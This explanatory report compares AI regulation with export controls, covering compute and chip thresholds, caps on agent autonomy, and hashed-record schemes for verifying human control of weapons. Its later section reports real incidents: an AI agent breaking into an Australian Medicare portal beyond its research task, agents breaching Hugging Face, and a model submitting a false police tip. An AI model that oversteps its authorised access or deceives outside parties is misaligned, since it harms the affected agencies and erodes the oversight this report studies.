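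In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had skipped the consultation that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in July that letters of this kind do not need the interagency review that licences do (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

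#### Whether using a model remotely is an export

When someone in Norway uses Fable 5, their question goes to Anthropic's servers, which send back an answer. The *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the servers. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been treating as the export: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration briefly added an entry for them to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Such a control would affect only the foreign employees who handle the weights, not customers.

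A model's answers do cross a border, and Just Security points out that a foreign user could try to obtain code for a missile guidance system without access to the weights. American regulations define controlled "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so some answers might qualify. However, Lutnick's letter did not identify a controlled item, and it covered recipes as well as guidance code.

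Most lawyers read the letter as covering access itself. But the Bureau had already issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought the Bureau lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it.

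The government's best reply is probably to point to *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough access lets someone copy a model's abilities, using the model differs little from receiving it. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

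The critics seem to have the stronger argument under the existing rules, but no court has ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That November, the Bureau sought to restrict remote use of advanced chips by requiring licences for the chips going into data centres, which avoided the question.

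A drafter has to define the restricted act as carefully as the restricted item. Lutnick's letter clearly identified the models it covered, but the term "export" comes from a law about things that move, and Fable 5 stayed on its servers. A rule requiring permission to "provide access to" a model would have been much clearer, although Congress might have needed to authorise it.

Another problem with naming products was that nobody could tell from the letter whether any company's next model with similar abilities would need a licence, or what Anthropic would have to change to escape the requirement. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the episode a step towards objective standards for all advanced models. Those standards would have to specify a function, such as writing working exploits, or a number, such as a score on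 a hacking test.

### Naming a function or naming a number

Export controls of both kinds have caught too much and too little:

| What the entry names | Caught too much | Caught too little |
|---|---|---|
| A function | Intrusion software: tools for testing networks and studying flaws | Geospatial software: programs that lack one of the four features |
| A number | Missile line: slow drones, in the American view | Missile line: missiles just short of 300 kilometres or 500 kilograms |

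Encryption controls also used a numerical threshold that covered too many products. Ruohonen and Kimppa recount that the Wassenaar states agreed in 1998 to control encryption products above a certain key length. Longer keys are harder to guess, and researchers were showing that many weaker systems were insecure, so businesses that wanted real protection needed the products that the list controlled. From 2000 the EU and the United States removed most restrictions on trade in encryption between them.

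The two kinds of entry put different burdens on exporters. A researcher who read the 2015 proposal on intrusion software could not be sure which of her tools would need a licence, and might have shared none of them out of caution. A missile designer can tell whether a design reaches the 300-kilometre range threshold. That certainty helps honest exporters comply, but less honest ones can use it to work out the smallest change that would avoid the control.

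The two kinds of definition also need different fixes. Officials narrowed the function-based entry on hacking tools by adding exemptions and asking about permission, which made it fairer but harder to apply. The US government relaxed the missile threshold by adding a speed limit, which was easy to apply but gave designers another number to design around.

Rules that restrict AI by type of action are likely to go wrong as function entries do. For example, a ban on breaking into computers would stop the hospital's security tester. Autonomy thresholds are more likely to go wrong as the missile line did. If a rule required a licence for any agent that works unattended for more than an hour, it would cover an agent running a harmless overnight backup but not one that moves money for 59 minutes and then waits for a click.

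## Setting thresholds and keeping them current

A numerical threshold can stop working even if nobody tries to evade it, because the technology it measures keeps improving. American export controls on supercomputers are a well-documented example. From the early 1990s, companies needed a licence to export computers to many countries if the machines exceeded a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

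### Supercomputers

The Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 MTOPS in 1992, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the old threshold would have covered an office PC. Successive administrations avoided this by raising the threshold. The figures below from 1996 onward are for exports to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

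| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | Time since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | 2 years |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | 3½ years |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 7 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 4 months |
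| January 2002 | 190,000 | 1 year |
| February 2006 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops", under a new formula | 4 years |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven changes to the threshold between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised it almost a thousandfold. On average, each change multiplied the threshold by about 2.7.

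Officials left the threshold alone for three and a half years, then raised it four times in 18 months. In 1999 the Arms Control Association reported that desktops of the time reached about 1,300 MTOPS and that Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the next year. The threshold for military buyers was still 2,000, so without a change officials would soon have been licensing ordinary PCs.

Congress made the threshold harder to update with a 1997 law that required the president to justify each increase in a report and delayed some changes by six months. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but the same law required him to keep them. The law also expressed the threshold in MTOPS, which had already been called a poor measure in a 1995 study for the government.

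Each presidential report had to say whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found the answers inadequate. For example, the president justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell such machines. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Officials had taken the prediction, without checking it, from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

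The 2006 change had similar problems. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, 28 of them would have needed no licence.

Buyers could also get around the threshold by linking slower computers into a *cluster*. By 2000, engineers had used parts that anyone could buy to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the threshold was 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) therefore called the whole system ineffective. The State Department thought clusters made fast computers impossible to control, but a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single fast machine. Experts at the Los Alamos laboratory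 said that clusters were easier to build than to run.

The officials mostly tracked which computers were on sale rather than which were dangerous. A computer that could help design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002. The Defense Department argued in 2006 that computers last only three to six years, so many of those already exported were becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a machine too old for the American government might still be useful to another country's military.

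Which side was right depends on the purpose of the control. If it is meant to preserve a lead, the threshold should rise as technology improves. If it is meant to keep certain actors from getting a particular ability, the threshold should stay where it is until so many sellers offer it that the control no longer prevents anything.

### Encryption keys

Limits on encryption became outdated in a different way. They capped the length of the secret key, measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits. Because that limit stayed fixed while computers got faster at guessing keys, the permitted products became less secure every year.

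In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit encryption key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The Wassenaar states still chose 56 bits as their main threshold that December. That threshold remains on their list, although the encryption in almost any phone now exceeds it. Governments have kept the control workable by exempting most everyday products instead of raising the number. Lewis, in *H200*, argues that the American restrictions mainly helped foreign software companies until the government lifted them.

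### Chips for AI

The American controls on AI chips rely on *total processing performance* (TPP), where

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed.

Nvidia's A100 chip can carry out 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The newer H100 can carry out about 989 trillion, so its TPP is about 15,830. Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the H100 gets the same score at 8 bits. The rule uses the highest score, so a company cannot reduce a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at another bit length.

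The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on this measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls* (Gupta and Reddie, 2023) notes that these numbers matched the A100 almost exactly.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which escaped the rule by exchanging data at 400 gigabytes a second. Slower links matter when thousands of chips train one model together, but the A800 computes as fast as the A100. Gupta and Reddie describe a similar gap for Cerebras's WSE-2, a chip as large as a dinner plate. It can keep a whole computation on one piece of silicon, so a limit on links between chips hardly affects it.

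In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the condition on links, so a TPP of at least 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. The rule now covered the A800 and also the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. The Bureau also had to stop companies from selling several smaller chips in place of one powerful chip, much as buyers had once clustered slow computers. It therefore added a threshold for *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600.

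For example, the H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,980, well below 4,800, but would still need a licence because its density would be unchanged. Ten equal chips would have a TPP of 1,583 each and would not need one, although linking that many small chips would lose some speed.

The 2023 rule also set lower thresholds, with lighter procedures for some exports. These thresholds cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fall just below both. Its TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16) is under the first threshold's 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is under the second's 3.2.

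| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20 gave up much more than the A800 had, since it has only 15% of the H100's computing speed. But its memory is faster than the H100's. Generating text with a trained model often depends more on memory speed than on computing speed, so the H20 was still a good chip for running chatbots. The 2023 rule had closed one gap by dropping a measure, but it didn't measure memory speed, which Nvidia then improved.

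In April 2025 officials went beyond the published thresholds and told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. They began granting licences that summer. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for somewhat faster chips and began to consider sales to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, as the H100 does. The threshold of 4,800 determines whether a chip needs a licence, and the newer limits affect whether a Chinese buyer can get one.

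Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the latest changes, from November 2026. Exporters now also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. The new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, counting linked sites together.

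A limit on the combined total handles clusters better than a limit on each machine. But as chips improve, fewer are needed to reach it. Reaching 12 million takes about 2,400 A100s, 760 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

### The threshold for model weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration added the weights of some AI models to the export control list. The entry, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A single H100 chip at full speed would need about 3,200 years to do that many. The entry exempted models whose developers had published the weights, as well as unpublished models weaker than the best published one. The second exemption would have relaxed the control automatically as published models improved.

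In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026. Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the state of the art. If the entry had stayed in force with the same threshold, it would not have covered those models.

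It might still have caught others. A commenter on backslashN's Shortform points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

The gap exists mainly because developers have learned to get more from the same amount of computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, abilities that took 10^26 operations at the start of 2025 would take less than 3 × 10^24 two years later. Computing has also become harder to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to account for 90–99% of the total. Developers now rely more on later stages and on material generated by other models, which the rules often leave out.

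Companies are also spending more on training, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will have exceeded 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold can therefore cover many unremarkable models while missing some of the most capable ones.

One response is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported by IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently. David Sacks objected that 10^25 is about a hundredth of what leading models use and that the rule would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold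 Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

Sacks spoke four days before Kaplan published figures showing that some leading models use far less compute than Sacks assumed. His worry about smaller companies is harder to dismiss, since a lower threshold would cover more of them. A tenfold cut would also make up for only about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

Another response is a threshold that rises automatically. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest model so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a dangerous model would no longer be covered once somebody trained a much larger one. Developers would also need to know how much computing their rivals used, which most companies keep secret.

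A third option is to measure something closer to the model's abilities. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers could not avoid such a limit by training more efficiently, because that would reduce the loss too. But later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

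Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's article that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Kaplan warns that a limit based only on loss would encourage companies to do more later-stage training, just as Nvidia kept the H20's memory fast when the rules limited its computing speed. He would combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can escape monitoring and how much they contribute to developing their successors.

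### Caps on unattended work

A threshold for autonomy will probably become outdated as quickly as a threshold for chips. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In 2024 and 2025, this length doubled roughly every four months, which is about eightfold growth per year.

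Suppose a regulator requires a licence for any agent that can complete eight-hour tasks, when the best agent can complete four-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months. The best agent would cross the threshold after four months and reach 32 hours after a year. A cheap agent a year behind the best would cross it after 16 months. By then the rule would cover products the regulator never thought worth licensing.

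The pace may have increased since then. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If this means task lengths now double every two months, they would grow 64-fold in a year.

American officials raised the supercomputer threshold by an average factor of 2.7 per change. A regulator raising the cap in steps of that size would have to revise it about every six months to keep up with a four-month doubling time, or about every three months with a two-month doubling time. Gupta and Reddie recommended updating the thresholds for AI chips every two years, which would be far too slow at either rate.

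A regulator could instead write the rule so that the cap rises automatically with expected growth, but the rate of growth changes too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the trend in METR's measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024, so a schedule based on earlier data would soon have fallen behind. The measure itself can also stop working. *My picture of the present in AI* reports that models have mostly reached the limit of what METR's older set of tasks can measure. MTOPS had a similar problem when processors changed and the formula no longer reflected their speed.

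A faster agent gets more done within a cap set in clock time, as with Anthropic's fast mode, so this kind of cap is less stable than it seems. If the payment agent can pay 500 invoices an hour this year and 4,000 next year, a one-hour cap on unattended work allows eight times as many mistakes before anyone looks. Companies will also press for a longer cap as their agents become able to work for days, possibly when faster agents are already weakening the rule.

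Limiting the possible damage would work better. For example, the agent might have to stop for review after paying out £10,000, however fast it works. Inflation would slowly reduce the real value of that limit, but improvements in AI would not.

### Levels defined by the human's role

A level of autonomy defined by what a person does has no numerical threshold to update. "A human approves every payment" will mean the same in ten years as it does now, though the cost of keeping a human in that role will change.

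The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows how quickly this can happen. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

Suppose a company has someone check 100 finished projects for half an hour each, which takes 50 hours in total. The time spent per bad project depends on how often the agent succeeds:

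| Agent's success rate | Bad projects among 100 | Checking time per bad project |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | About 97 | 31 minutes |
| 41.3% | About 59 | 51 minutes |
| 99% (hypothetical) | 1 | 50 hours |

If the agent succeeded at 2.5% of tasks, nobody would use its work without checking it, so a rule that required checks would add almost no effort. At a 99% success rate, people would have to spend 50 hours checking to find one failure, though that failure could still be serious. The company would then be more tempted to follow the rule only on paper, even though its wording would be just as clear.

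A regulator can limit mandatory human approval to actions where a mistake would be expensive or irreversible. This leaves people with fewer actions to review, but someone has to decide which actions qualify and revise the list as agents take on new kinds of work.

### Bans on types of action

An action-type rule also keeps its meaning as AI improves, and a more capable agent should find it easier to obey. But it becomes outdated when people find new ways to cause the same harm. For instance, if a rule bans transfers to unverified accounts, a scammer could persuade the agent to buy gift vouchers and email him the codes. The rule's author would then have to add vouchers to the ban.

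When a ban ages in this way, the gap may stay hidden until somebody exploits it, because officials can't detect it by comparing the rule with a chart. By contrast, anyone could tell that the supercomputer threshold needed attention when desktops approached 2,000 MTOPS.

Numerical thresholds are also often easier to change in law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the Commission can change that figure unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. But adding a ban to Article 5 requires new legislation.

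## Checking whether a rule is kept

To enforce a rule that restricts types of action, an inspector must establish that a forbidden effect occurred and who caused it. If the rule restricts degrees of autonomy instead, the inspector must establish whether a human controlled a particular decision, which is seldom clear from the effect itself.

If a missile destroys a clinic, investigators can photograph the ruins, count the dead and often identify the missile from its fragments, without knowing anything about its software. But they can't tell from the ruins whether an operator or a computer chose the target.

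Rules that restrict AI by degree of autonomy have one advantage for inspectors. An operator who obeys an approval rule can produce a record of each approval, whereas a company that obeys a ban can only point to an absence of violations. The best-developed proposal for checking autonomous weapons is designed to make such records hard to fake.

### Why inspecting the software is not enough

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Gubrud and Altmann considered how to check compliance with a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. They found this difficult because the same drone can be both. A remotely controlled drone may already find, track and rank targets, then wait for its operator to approve an attack. Making it autonomous could take only a changed setting or a software update.

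To rule out an autonomous mode, an inspector would have to read all of a drone's code. Armies would refuse, and even an inspector with full access could hardly be sure of finding a hidden option. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that a clean result would also not stay reliable for long, because the army could load a different version once the inspector had left.

A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, since inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and mountings under the wings. Altmann considers it too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

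### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking attacks after they have happened. Their treaty would require a responsible human to control every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and armies would have to keep evidence of this.

The scheme relies on a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become a code of 64 characters.

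The scheme works like this:

1. An operator selects a target and orders the attack. Her console records the video and data she saw, her commands, a view of her hands on the controls, and codes that identify her and her commander.
2. A "glass box" on the console, so called because anyone may know how it works, calculates a hash of this record and adds the time of the order.
3. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fired, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. The console sends its hash and time to this box immediately after the attack.
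4. The army keeps the full records. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and times, which reveal nothing about tactics.
5. Months later, when the information no longer affects the fighting, the organisation asks for the records of certain attacks. It recalculates the hashes and compares them with those it already holds.

Suppose the console recorded an order at 14:03:07. A shot at 14:03:09 would be consistent with human control, but the order could not have caused a shot at 14:03:05. If the army later edited the video to show a different target, the hash would no longer match. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would need to send its data to the control station beforehand.

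Altmann would let inspectors choose attacks at random as well as on suspicion, and the random checks don't have to cover a large share of attacks. If 1% of an army's attacks had no human control, and a check always exposed such an attack, a random sample of 100 attacks would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^100). A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance.

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but not that the record was true. An army could seat an operator in front of the console's camera while a computer issued the commands. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person, though they suggest physical keys that each operator must guard and use. A record of approvals also cannot, by itself, show that an approval was only nominal. And a weapon that the army never declared would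 have no glass box.

The delay is another weakness. Mittelsteadt cites a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted verification to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. A check several months after an attack may come after the war is over. Altmann accepts the delay because monitoring a battlefield live could help the enemy, and no army would agree to it. The records might still deter officers who expect someone to ask for them. Altmann also acknowledges that researchers have not yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

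### Opening part of the machine

Mittelsteadt tries to make inspections before an attack more useful. He starts from the idea that a drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, sensors and weapon release, and an army might open some of them to inspectors without revealing the rest.

The closed subsystems would be "quarantine zones", which inspectors would assume contain AI. The weapon-release subsystem would be a "verification zone", where inspectors could read the code and trace each source of commands. They can rule out AI as the source of a command to fire if such commands can come only from a human's console through code they have read, but not if one can come from a quarantine zone. A short program at the boundary, called a checkpoint, could let a closed navigation system pass on a target's coordinates while blocking any command to fire.

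This would greatly reduce what an army has to reveal, but it would verify only one of the three functions in the Geneva definition. The checkpoint shows that a human must start the engagement, but AI in a closed zone may already have identified and selected the target. Mittelsteadt also warns that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way, and that opening parts of them could help hackers.

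He considers several other methods, some of which would tell inspectors whether an approved system has changed since their visit:

| Method | What it could show | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for specialised AI chips | Whether a large drone has the hardware for fast AI | Ordinary processors can run AI too, especially on small drones |
| Hashing the approved software | Whether the code has changed | A harmless update also changes the hash |
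| Scrambling the code so that it runs but nobody can read it | Whether two copies match, while hiding how they work | Experts could undo the best methods in about a day |
| Measuring the processor's electromagnetic emissions | Whether the system is running unfamiliar code | Wear, power lines and radar jammers can alter the signal |

Hashing partly answers Altmann's objection, because inspectors could learn that the army had loaded a different version. They would have to return to check, unless the drone carried a device that regularly broadcast its hash, and few armies would want their drones to broadcast anything during a war.

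The emissions method has some experimental support. In research funded by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, a similar technique detected malware more than 99% of the time. But a military drone flies through changing electronic interference, and AI that handles varied data may emit varied signals even when nobody has changed its code. Mittelsteadt presents the sensor as a theoretical device.

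### Examining recovered drones

All of these methods need the consent of the army under inspection. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes that investigators could work without that consent by collecting drones that have crashed or been shot down and taking them apart. They would have plenty of material from Ukraine, where the two sides have fielded more than a million drones.

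A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and video. Its hardware also offers clues. Kallenborn argues that a drone unable to receive commands probably operated by itself, while one without an AI chip probably could not have chosen its own targets.

Neither clue is conclusive. An army can program a drone to fly to fixed coordinates, so a drone without a receiver may still have hit a target that a human chose. And because ordinary processors can run AI, as Mittelsteadt notes, a small drone without a special chip might still select targets. The hardest case is a drone with both a receiver and an AI chip, which could have been under human control or selected its own target. Only its logs could show which happened on its last flight, and the army may have encrypted them. Sophisticated drones may also destroy themselves, and a drone that hits its target may leave little to examine.

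Investigators could also study how drones behave. If hundreds of drones respond separately to events, they are unlikely to have a human operator each, and a reaction within a fraction of a second is too fast for a person. Investigators would again have to rule out that the drones were following a programmed route.

A case from Libya shows how much can be disputed without such evidence. In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. If he was right, the drone's use in Libya would not have broken a rule against autonomous attacks, but Turkish systems would still break a rule against weapons capable of making them.

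### Finding forbidden actions

An inspector enforcing an action-type rule can often get evidence from someone other than the suspect. The recipient's bank has a record of a forbidden payment, and the owner of a hacked server may notice the intrusion. Regulators can also require companies to keep logs and report incidents. Detection can still be slow when the victim notices nothing, as two cases from 2026 show.

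Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had been researching medical spending and had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

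The other case began on 18 July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip went to spam, and no homicide detective received it.

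| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 19 June | 18 July |
| Company found out | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Company told the agency | 10 September, 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |

In both cases, the agency learned what had happened from the company. Services Australia then took another day and a half to notice OpenAI's email, which had gone to an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

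OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing old activity after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI delayed telling Australia because it wanted to give a full account, and later apologised, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. It also decided which incidents were serious enough to disclose, and left out the agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare because this "seemed consistent with public access".

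A legal deadline for reporting would shorten the time between discovery and notification, but most of the delay in both cases came before discovery. To reduce that delay, companies would have to search their logs sooner, and the logs are enormous. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan that missed a serious incident. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with the evaluator METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

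Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The search flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This search was far more thorough than the first, but it relied on one of the company's own models to judge the others. An outside evaluator's request for records had already led to the discovery of something the first scan had missed, which is a good reason to give outsiders regular access.

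Outsiders still depend on companies for much of their information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the police tip, does not name the organisations affected. Anthropic wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and some had asked not to be named. The omission is reasonable, but it stops the public from checking Anthropic's judgement that the effects were minimal.

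Regulators could adapt Gubrud and Altmann's scheme for such logs. If companies deposited hashes of their logs every day, they could keep the contents private but could not quietly rewrite them after an incident. The hashes would not show whether the companies had left anything out of the logs.

### Who did it, and who ordered it

Tracing an action to its source is often harder than detecting it. A server's log typically shows the network address a request came from, but not whether a person or an AI agent sent it. Investigators may have to trace the address to a hosting company, then to a customer, then to the agent's own records. Each step needs a different organisation's cooperation. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic could connect the tip to Claude because it had kept the transcript. A criminal who runs an open model on a server rented under a false name can delete the transcripts.

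Even with complete records, someone has to decide who is responsible. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the Medicare breach took place "during internal training and evaluation", and the models had no authorisation for what they did. The agent's task was only to research medical spending, and it lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Claude Haiku was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic had in effect given it a short list of action-type rules, against logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. The list omitted a rule against submitting forms.

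No customer had ordered either act, and no employee seems to have done so. A law that only forbade users to break into computers or send false tips to the police would probably not have covered either. A ban that applied to whoever runs an agent would cover OpenAI and Anthropic if it did not require them to have intended the result. It would also have to cover internal tests whenever the agent can reach the real internet.

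An approval rule would have been easier to enforce here once the transcripts came to light. An inspector would only have to establish that the agent acted on an outside website without anyone's approval, and would not have to decide whether reading a server's settings counts as a breach or whether a vague tip is a false report.

### End-use checks and chips that report their location

Export officials have long had to find out what happens to an item after it leaves the country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security uses *end-use checks*, in which officials visit a foreign buyer before granting a licence or after the goods arrive. It completed about 1,500 in the 2023 fiscal year, when it received roughly 38,000 licence applications. Only about a dozen of its export control officers work abroad, so embassy staff and visiting teams do some of the checks.

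Inspectors can visit a site to confirm that a machine is where the buyer said it would be, but finding out how the buyer uses it is much harder. GAO reported in 2004 that the Commerce Department had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern over three years and had checked 428 of them after shipment, about 6%. Officials often did not check whether buyers were obeying the conditions of their licences, and many lacked the technical training to do so.

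Checks also need the host government's permission. In China, the commerce ministry has to agree to each visit, and it has sometimes delayed visits for long periods. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, the Bureau can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days, the Bureau can move the buyer to the Entity List, which imposes much stricter licence requirements. The Bureau therefore doesn't have to prove misuse before it acts. A rule on AI could similarly treat a missing approval record as a violation, so that a company doesn't benefit from losing its logs.

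AI chips could make some visits unnecessary by reporting their own location. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only its built-in secret key can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds.

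If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in China, because Hainan, China's nearest large island, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A slow reply proves little because networks also add delays. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's key and answers from another place.

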